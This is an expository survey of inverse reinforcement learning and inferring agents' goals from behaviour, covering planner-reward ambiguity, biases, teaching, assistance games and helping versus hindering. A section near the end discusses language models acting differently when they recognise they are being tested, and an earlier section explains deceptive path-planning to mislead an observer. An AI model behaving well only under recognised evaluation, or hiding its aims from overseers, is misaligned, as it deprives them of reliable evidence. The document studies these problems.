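Disconnecting a lever or jamming a flap reveals what an animal wants only if the observer knows how the animal makes decisions. Suppose a man presses the tea button on the office drinks machine every morning and never the coffee button. He may prefer tea and choose the drink he prefers. He may prefer coffee but always choose the drink he wants less. Or he may have no preference and press the same button out of habit.

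In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe this problem with two unknowns, a planner p and a reward function R, which together produce a policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same one:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
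| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Tea |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Any reward function can fit any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that policy. Observing the man in more situations doesn't help. If he switches to coffee when the tea is stale, he could be a maximiser who dislikes stale tea or a minimiser who loves it. This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity that remains when the agent is known to be rational, which can often be reduced by observing the agent in a second environment.

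This also matters to anyone who wants to help the man. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy a helper follows, some reward function fits the man's behaviour and makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They then describe three pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

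- The planner follows the policy whatever the reward, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner takes the largest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the smallest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these three pairs of a planner and a reward function needs only a few lines of code on top of a program for the policy. No pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself, because running the planner on the reward function generates the policy. These three are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.

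They argue that the pair we would call correct is more complex, because it has to specify every bias. For example, people offer more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security number, an effect called anchoring. A correct pair must specify how strong this effect is in each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. A correct pair may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If a brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for its policy might describe both. The three odd pairs would then be slightly longer than the correct one.

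Their argument about reversed rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture. Swapping "maximise" for "minimise" in the planner and changing the sign of every reward leaves the policy the same and barely changes the program's length. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so if the reversed planner and reward took two more bits than the correct ones, they would be a quarter as likely. Which version is shorter also depends on the programming language.

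Physics has the same problem, but it is harmless there. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rewritten version that makes identical predictions. A physicist can use either version, but a helper would bring a man different drinks depending on whether it concluded "he likes tea" or "he likes coffee and always chooses badly". *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes preferences to predict behaviour, from the stance of a helper, who attributes them in order to satisfy them.

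### What people assume about one another

People make these judgments all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which reward functions are likely. One such assumption is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which would rule out the perverse coffee lover.

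Agreement doesn't prove that an assumption is true, but there is good reason to trust this one when the observed agent is a person, because the observer has the same kind of brain. That reason is weaker for an octopus or a computer program. People also agree less about details than about obvious cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

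When an agent's behaviour fits more than one goal, evidence about how it makes decisions might help. In a published example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She may want money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that she will lose. The reward functions for these two goals are exact opposites in this hand. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

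That works only if we know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and a brain has no labelled variables. We could also watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, or ask her. But her play and her answers are also behaviour, and to interpret them we have to assume that she pursues what she wants and says what she means.

### What a wrong model of the agent does to the answer

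Most observers assume a particular model of how the agent plans. If the agent decides in some other way, that model is misspecified. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard assumptions can tolerate with unlimited data.

| The observer assumes | When the observer learns which policies are best | When the observer learns how all policies rank |
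|---|---|---|
| Optimal choices | Only if the assumption is exactly right | Never |
| The Boltzmann rule | If the agent takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | If the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, with any β |
| Causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | If the agent follows this rule, with any amount of randomness |

Suppose a commuter takes the best of three routes on 60% of days, the worst on 35% and the middle one on 5%. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will correctly identify her favourite but rank the other two in the wrong order.

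Mistakes about how the agent discounts the future are more dangerous. Suppose a man can go straight home or stop at the pub first. The pub is worth 90 to him, and the hangover one step later is worth −100. With a discount factor of 0.89, stopping is worth 90 − 89 = 1, so he tends to stop there. An observer who thinks his discount factor is 0.91 calculates 90 − 91 = −1 and rejects the true explanation. The opposite rewards, −90 for the pub and +100 for the hangover, give −90 + 91 = 1 and fit his behaviour, so the observer may conclude that he dislikes the pub and goes there to get the hangover.

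In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. However small the observer's error about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 from the true one, as almost all reward functions are. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so errors about the discount factor are likely.

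Small errors in the observed policy, such as those from a limited sample, can also be serious. If the man barely cares whether he goes to the pub, a few unusual evenings could reverse his apparent preference.

These are worst cases. Ruling out implausible rewards helps, as it did with the rat's lever. An observer who doubts that anyone enjoys hangovers would reject the opposite explanation. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results. For instance, if only one kind of step carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. But the restriction has to be correct, and behaviour alone can't establish that it is.

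### Temptation and false belief

The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random, so it works poorly for mistakes that people repeat. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict her smoking perfectly and still infer the wrong preferences. They suggest building such mistakes into the planner and inferring them along with the preferences.

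One of these mistakes is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how steeply the agent discounts. Unlike exponential discounting, it can reverse a preference as time passes. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

Suppose k is 1 per minute, a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 12. There are two identical doughnut shops, one of them on the direct route to the café.

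| Option | Minutes from the start | Value at the start | Value outside the second doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop | 4 | 1.20 | – |
| Second doughnut shop | 5 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Café by the direct route | 7 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Café by a detour | 8 | 1.33 | – |

Alice is "naive", meaning that she expects her future self to share her present priorities. She sets off directly for the café but goes into the second doughnut shop when she passes it. Beth has the same preferences but is "sophisticated", so she predicts that she would give in and takes the detour.

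An optimal planner with a fixed preference would not take either walk. If Alice had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the first shop. An observer who knows that she is naive and rarely acts at random, and who knows the values of k and the doughnut, can infer from her walk that the café is worth between 9.6 and 18 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the first shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second.

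The observer usually doesn't know the agent's preferences, initial beliefs, discounting, randomness or type (naive, sophisticated or neither), so Evans and colleagues computed a joint posterior over all of them. This allows for other explanations, such as Alice not knowing that the first shop was open.

They compared the model with people's judgments. When 120 participants knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it choose the café before, they rated explanations about temptation highest. Another 71 participants, who lacked that background, more often wrote explanations based on false beliefs or on a preference for one shop over the other, as the model predicted.

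In the last experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and take the detour to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split and is only weak evidence that people favoured the café. But they weren't just counting choices, which would have favoured doughnuts two to one.

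### Learning the biases from data

Building the wrong bias into a model of the agent can be worse than building in none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and an AI system trying to help her might then delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

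Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and output the policy that a particular kind of agent would follow. They simulated 12 kinds of agent on 14-by-14 grids, including optimal, short-sighted and overconfident ones. Because Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes the task impossible without further assumptions, the researchers supposed that each agent plans in the same way on every grid, and tried two ways of adding more information:

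1. **Some rewards are known.** The network learns the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards. The researchers then fix the planner and adjust the rewards to explain another 1,000 policies.
2. **The agent is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed policies.

Each method's score is the true reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the reward that the method inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. The method in the last column uses an exact planning calculation instead of a network and assumes the agent is optimal.

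| Observed agent | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, starting near optimal | Exact planner assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Random errors only | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
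| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

The biases themselves affected the observer's inferences surprisingly little. Wrongly assuming that the agent was optimal led to very poor inferences about some agents that made random errors, but did little harm for biased agents that made none. Shah and colleagues suggest that these biased agents still tended to reach the best square, from which the observer could infer most of what mattered.

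When the second method did not start from a near-optimal planner, its score fell from 86% to 3%. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since nothing then biased the network towards a maximiser rather than a minimiser.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the errors of a neural planner outweigh the benefit of learning an agent's biases. This holds for agents without random errors, where the exact planner usually did best, but both learned planners beat the exact planner across the full set of 12 agents. All the agents were simulated. The assumption that an agent plans in the same way everywhere is less plausible for real people, who may be overconfident at work and cautious at home.

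A known bias can even make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent choosing between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent avoids the hole whichever reward it prefers, so its behaviour doesn't reveal its preference. An overoptimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. This helps the observer only if the observer knows that the agent is optimistic.

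### Limited planning, memory and attention

Some mistakes happen because planning is hard. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that searches for a while, starts on the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. A random "budget" limits how many states the agent considers in each search. The search favours states with a low total cost f, which is the cost of getting there plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal:

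P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/T)

A model that puts randomness in the agent's planning resembles the Boltzmann rule, which puts it in the agent's actions. In the planning model, the agent deliberately carries out its plan once it has one, so a few steps can be strong evidence about its goal.

To infer the goal, the researchers developed an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It works with a collection of hypothetical agents, or "particles", each with a goal and a partial plan:

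1. Draw the particles' goals from the prior.
2. After each new observation, move every particle one step further along its plan. If its plan has run out or no longer fits the situation, run a new search from there.
3. Give more weight to particles whose predicted state matches the observed one.
4. If a few particles have most of the weight, copy them and drop the unlikely ones. The algorithm can also try new goals, or replan from the point where a particle went wrong.
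5. Add up the weights of the particles with each goal to estimate its probability.

SIPS doesn't have to solve the planning problem for every goal in advance, and it can recognise a goal that the agent will never reach. In one maze, an agent needs two keys to get a blue gem, but uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck. SIPS infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

The researchers compared how SIPS and Bayesian IRL, which assumes the Boltzmann rule, performed once the observer had seen three-quarters of each path. They also tested a version of Bayesian IRL that was given the full paths in advance, which would be impossible in practice.

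| Task (possible goals) | SIPS picks the right goal | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with the paths in advance | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi (3) | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Keys and gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Attacking computer servers (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28 | 1,069 |

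SIPS was much faster than Bayesian IRL on the larger problems. It was also more accurate on them, but this is less impressive because Bayesian IRL mostly failed for lack of computation. When given the paths in advance, Bayesian IRL picked the right goal more often than SIPS in every task.

However, SIPS matched people's judgments better. In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths through the keys-and-gems mazes, its correlation with their average judgments was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL, which was given the paths in advance. When an agent turned back to fetch a second key, people's judgments about its goal changed, and so did SIPS's inferences. Bayesian IRL's inferences did not, because under the Boltzmann rule an agent is fairly likely to undo a step by accident.

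SIPS was also tested on real people, whose planning method was unknown, and it identified the right goal for 73% and 79% of their paths in two of the tasks. But it still needs a finite list of possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes that restriction for robots that learn tasks from a few demonstrations. It represents the demonstrator's intention as a computer program, which can include subgoals and the order of steps, and allows for limits in how the demonstrator plans both the task and the physical movements.

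Agents can also forget things or fail to notice them. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some irrational behaviour to imperfect memory, and uses a particle-based method to infer the agent's memory limits and other hidden variables. The model assumes that both the agent and the observer know how the world works, and its account of memory is probably too simple to describe human memory.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies a similar idea to driving. A driver who hits a cyclist may not have noticed her, which is very different from not caring about her. The researchers simulated drivers with 215 combinations of attention biases in scenes from real traffic, and reliably recovered the biases from 80 trajectories per combination. They have not tested the method on the biases of real drivers, and it assumes that a driver chooses what to attend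 to at the start and never changes it.

### Inferring what kind of mind an agent has

All of these models start with some idea of what kind of agent they are describing. People often have to work this out as well, for instance when they meet a baby or an unfamiliar animal. Burger and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental inference*, treat this as a choice between models, where each kind of mind m is a different account of how behaviour arises:

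P(m | behaviour) ∝ P(m) Σ P(behaviour | goal, m) P(goal | m)

Suppose an animal watches someone hide food in one of two boxes, and a researcher thinks the animal is equally likely to remember or not remember where the food is. An animal that remembers goes to the right box 95% of the time, and one that doesn't goes there half the time. If the animal picks the right box four times out of four, the probability that it remembers rises from 50% to 93%.

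In Burger and Jara-Ettinger's experiment, participants watched videos of moving shapes and, from a few seconds of movement, accurately inferred what the agents could represent. Such inferences still need assumptions about goals. An animal that remembers perfectly but wants to avoid the food would go to the wrong box, and an observer who was sure it wanted the food would conclude it had a poor memory.

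## What happens when the agent knows it is observed

The methods so far assume that an agent's actions affect only the world. An agent that knows someone is watching may also choose actions for their effect on what the watcher believes. The likelihood then has to include that effect, for instance through an extra term in the value of each action:

value of a = Q(s,a) + κ P_obs(goal|a)

P_obs is the probability that an unsuspecting observer, using the ordinary Boltzmann likelihood, assigns to the agent's true goal after seeing action a. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses a term of this kind to model people who teach, with κ setting how much they care about being understood. A negative κ would describe an agent that wants the observer to misread its goal.

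The woman on the nine squares wants coffee from the top right corner. With even priors and β = 1, an unsuspecting observer who sees her first step assigns a probability of 82% to coffee being her goal if she steps east, 50% if she steps north or south, and 18% if she steps west. The table shows what she does if she cares what the observer infers.

| First step | Ignores the observer (κ = 0) | Wants to be understood (κ = 3) | Wants to be misread (κ = −3) |
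|---|---|---|---|
| North | 37.6% | 24.0% | 41.8% |
| East | 37.6% | 63.3% | 15.9% |
| South | 16.7% | 10.7% | 18.6% |
| West | 8.1% | 2.0% | 23.7% |
| Probability of coffee after a step east, if the observer knows κ | 82% | 97% | 40% |

Depending on κ, the same step east can be good evidence for coffee, very good evidence for it, or weak evidence against it. An observer who doesn't know κ has to infer it along with the goal, the beliefs and the planner. A woman who realises that the observer has allowed for her κ then has a reason to change her behaviour again.

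### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, studied people who want to be understood. In their model, a teacher picks a trajectory j according to how strongly it would lead an ordinary observer to the true reward function R:

P_show(j|R) ∝ P_obs(R|j)^α

The larger α is, the more consistently the teacher picks the most informative trajectory. The same principle applies to teaching by example. The lists 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 both consist of even numbers, but a learner who sees the first will probably conclude that the lesson is about the number 2.

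In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. The second group took the route that best distinguished their goal from the others on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group. They did this even though every path ended at the goal, so a partner who watched to the end would have known the goal anyway.

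The second experiment gave the demonstrators more to teach, because each of three tile colours could be safe or lose people two points, while white tiles were always safe. People who were just doing the task took an efficient route, but those demonstrating it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on them when they could have used white tiles, and went back and forth over the boundaries between them. The demonstrators revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. An observer who assumed that the demonstrators were behaving efficiently might have concluded that they liked coloured tiles.

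The detours helped a standard IRL algorithm that did not model teaching. When Ho and colleagues gave it both sets of paths, it learned the true rewards better from the people who were showing. However, the algorithm could not give tiles a positive reward, which ruled out the most obvious misreading, that the tiles on the detours were themselves rewarding.

### Movements designed for a viewer

Robots can also make their goals easier to infer. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) call motion predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. When a robot's hand reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects, the movement is predictable, but for a while the hand could be heading for either. Swinging out first, away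 from the other object, makes the movement less predictable but more legible.

To plan such a movement, the robot uses an inverse-planning model of its observer and adjusts its path to raise the probability the model assigns to the true goal early on. The robot can exaggerate too much, because the model considers only the listed objects and so counts an ever wider swing as better evidence for the right one. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), the same researchers found that exaggeration helped people up to a point, but beyond it they became confused and less confident about what the robot was doing. The researchers therefore limit how inefficient the path can be. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) applies the idea to robots that share hallways with people, adding a cost for unclear motion to the usual costs for safety, efficiency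 and avoiding obstacles.

Animators have the same problem, except that their characters don't need to get anything done. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that searches for an animation that would lead an inverse planner to a chosen conclusion. In one example, a robot is supposed to be helping a walking cube of cheese. If both characters follow their best policies, the cheese may reach its goal by itself while the robot stands somewhere else, apparently indifferent. The program instead looks for a script that keeps the inverse planner's probability that the robot is helping high at every moment. In the resulting script, the robot pushes the cheese to its goal and steps back.

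Among 98 viewers, an average of 73% recognised helping in these animations, compared with 6% when the characters just followed their best policies. For hindering, the figures were 62% and 29%. Some of the improvement came from factors other than the characters' choice of actions, because the program could also choose the opening positions and decide when the cheese's unreliable steps succeeded.

The method can also create false impressions. Chandra and colleagues animated a figure dragging a light box up a hill while miming the effort of dragging a heavy one. Viewers judged its box to be heavier than an equally light box dragged by a figure that wasn't pretending 96% of the time, and heavier than a box that really weighed five times as much 69% of the time.

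### A game with one hidden reward

In the experiments on showing, the learner only watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the learner a second player. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns from what the person does. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

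This differs from ordinary IRL in two ways. First, the robot always aims to increase the person's reward, so seeing that someone wants coffee should not make it want coffee itself. Second, the person has a reason to teach, because a robot that understands θ will be more useful later. The most efficient way to make coffee may teach the robot poorly, for example by not showing it where the spare beans are.

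Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best demonstration can differ from the action that would be best if the robot weren't there. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and expects the person to make whatever is worth most at the time. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more.

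| The person makes | Value of those items | The robot's estimate of θ | The robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 51.00 |

Two staples are worth slightly more to the person, but the robot learns less from them, because someone working alone would make two staples for any θ below one half. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10 from the robot's work. More generally, making two staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to a total value of 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone working alone would have a reason to do so only at exactly 0.5.

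Finding the best pair of policies is much harder in larger games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor, and again found that the person teaches and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, consider a game that repeats many times while the person's preferences change. Their efficient algorithms eventually obtain at least 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would obtain, and they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

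The strongest practical result so far is in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant helps a human player build a house in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the player can see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next actions, and searches ahead using those predictions.

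With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only 3% and saved about four actions. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one extra block, it removed the others.

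Laidlaw and colleagues based their simulated player on recordings of five people, who built alone in half the sessions and with a helper in the other half. They didn't program it to teach. The result is good evidence that an assistant can act well while uncertain about a very complicated goal, but weaker evidence about the value of deliberate teaching.

### The risk of seeing a lesson where there is none

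Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which it helps a robot a great deal to assume that people are teaching it. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each, with the person going first. The target shape needs either two more blocks at the sides, or one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 25% chance that the person wants the first shape, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone working alone on the first shape would always do this, and someone working alone on the second would do it half the time. A robot that takes the action literally raises the probability of the first shape to only 40%, so it puts its own block on top. The person has no way to get the first shape, however rational the robot thinks they are.

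A robot that expects a signal reasons differently. Someone who wanted the second shape could have put a block on top, which would have settled the matter at no cost. Since this person didn't, they must want the first shape. Following each combination through gives the chance that the pair builds the right shape:

| | The person builds as if alone | The person chooses blocks as signals |
|---|---|---|
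| The robot takes actions literally | 75% | 75% |
| The robot expects signals | 62.5% | 100% |

A robot that expects signals from a person does worst when the person sends none. Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players have the same payoff, mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person, and may be worse. This is because a robot does best when its assumption about the person is correct, and a teacher by definition does at least as well as an ordinary person when paired with a robot that assumes the person is ordinary.

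They then tested both kinds of robot on data from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof suggests, assuming that people were teaching when they weren't was a worse mistake than assuming they weren't when they were. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who *were* trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan attribute this to variation in how much people teach, which hurts the robot that relies on teaching, but estimating how much each person was teaching didn't help.

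Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals at least gives people more control. Anyone who learns its code can get either shape from it, which isn't true of the literal robot. That is a good argument for a robot someone uses every day, but a weaker argument for one that meets strangers.

### Hiding a destination

An agent can also use the same model to mislead the observer. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy taking an important passenger to one of several places, while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy can hide its real destination by making several look equally likely, or show a false one by making it look more likely than the real one.

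Their observer considers how much closer the convoy has come to each place. If c(x,y) is the cost of the cheapest route from x to y, s is the start and n is the convoy's present position, the most likely destination g is the one with the lowest value of

c(n,g) − c(s,g)

On any route, there is a last deceptive point, after which the real destination is always the most likely one. The convoy can't delay this point indefinitely, because every destination has a radius within which it is the most likely whatever route the convoy took. For a real destination A and a decoy B in open country, setting the two cost differences equal gives

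radius = ½[c(A,B) + c(s,A) − c(s,B)]

Suppose A and B are both 10 km from the start and 12 km from each other. The radius is then 6 km, and the point that hides the destination longest is halfway between A and B.

| Route to A | Total distance | Distance left when A becomes the most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to A | 10 km | 10 km |
| 5 km towards the halfway point, then to A | 11.7 km | 6.7 km |
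| All the way to the halfway point, then to A | 14 km | 6 km |
| To B first, then to A | 22 km | 6 km |

Most of the concealment needs only a short detour. An extra 1.7 km of driving hides the destination until the last 6.7 km, and another 2.3 km hides it for only 700 metres more. Sometimes the agent needs no detour. On the nine squares, the radius around the café is one step, so the woman can walk two steps north along a shortest route and stand next to both shops before she reveals which she wants. If the decoy is further along the same road, the radius is zero.

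Driving to B first takes much longer and hides A no better at the end, but it sends the assassin to the wrong town until the convoy reaches the halfway point on its way back. This works only if the observer is naive, and *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes this observer as naive. If the convoy always visits the wrong town first, an observer who knows its habits can infer its destination from the first turn. The route to the halfway point is safer because it is the same for both towns, so knowing the trick doesn't help. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes another option, which is to keep switching at random between goals, sometimes including the real one. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder problem of repeatedly hiding a goal from an observer that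 learns.

### Tests that a language model recognises

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains that language models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about a model's goals, because a model with an unwanted goal might also behave well. If such a model would behave well in every test it recognised, good results in those tests would not change the probability that the model being tested has an unwanted goal.

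How much a model's ability to recognise tests matters depends on whether recognition varies from test to test. Suppose a model with an unwanted goal would misbehave in 40% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does, while a model without that goal always behaves well. An observer who initially thinks the two equally likely sees good behaviour in all ten tests.

| Which tests the model recognises | Probability of the unwanted goal after ten good results |
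|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Each one with a 50% chance, independently | 10% |
| Either all or none, with a 50% chance of each | 33% |

In the last case, a thousand more tests of the same kind would leave the probability at 33%. Only a different kind of evidence could lower it, such as behaviour in situations that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use. This is a special case of the difficulty of predicting an agent in new conditions, where the condition that changes is whether an observer is present.

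Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. An observer who learns that a model recognised a test should give less weight to its good behaviour there, but how much less depends on how often such models act on that recognition.

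## Inferring who is helping or competing with whom

When several agents share a space, some of their goals concern one another. A woman who steps into the path of a man walking to the café may want coffee herself, or she may want to stop him getting any. An observer can tell these goals apart only by working out what he wants and whether she cares if he gets it.

### Helping and hindering

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, model this by putting one agent's reward inside another's. If agent j wants to help or hinder agent i, its reward is

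Rⱼ = ρ E[Rᵢ] − c(aⱼ)

E[Rᵢ] is the reward that j expects i to get, c(aⱼ) is the cost of j's own action, and ρ sets how much j cares about i, with positive values for a helper and negative values for a hinderer. To estimate E[Rᵢ], j needs a model of how i plans. This does not lead to an infinite regress, because i does not model j's planning in turn and treats j as moving more or less at random.

Suppose j could push a boulder out of i's way in three moves. In the model, each move reduces j's reward by 1 and each turn standing still reduces it by 0.1, so pushing the boulder leaves j 2.7 worse off than standing still. If it raises i's expected reward by 1.8, it is worth doing only if ρ is more than 1.5. An observer who sees j push the boulder aside learns that j is helping and roughly how much j cares. A hinderer would leave that boulder where it is, but might make the same effort to push one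 into i's way.

The observer usually doesn't know i's goal either, so the calculation sums the probability of the observed actions over every goal i might have. The observer can then conclude that j is helping i before knowing what i is trying to do.

Ullman and colleagues tested the model with 24 animations of a large agent and a small one in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one and, in half the animations, a boulder. Twenty adults saw each animation stopped at three points and then in full, which made 96 displays. After each display, they chose whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the small agent.

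The researchers compared inverse planning with a model that used only ten motion cues, such as the distance between the agents and whether it was shrinking. The table shows each model's correlation with people's average judgments.

| The large agent's possible goal | Inverse planning | Motion cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

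Motion cues were enough to identify a goal that was an object and to detect that the large agent's goal was social, but they were poor at separating helping from hindering, because both involve staying near the small agent. In one animation, the large agent walked onto the flower, then stepped off it and blocked the small agent's path. An agent that wanted the flower would have stayed there, so people and the inverse-planning model both became confident that the large agent was hindering. Eight frames later, the cue model still did not clearly favour either helping or hindering.

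The cue model also generalised badly. When the researchers fitted it to the animations without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with people's judgments was only 0.42.

People and the inverse-planning model disagreed about one scenario. The small agent was about to reach the room with the flower when the large one pushed it one step forward from behind and then went off to the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping. In the model, it was not, because the small agent would have got there anyway and a helper could have avoided the effort of pushing. Ullman and colleagues acknowledge a related gap: people often help with goals they think are very unlikely to succeed, but in the model such help has almost no value to the helper.

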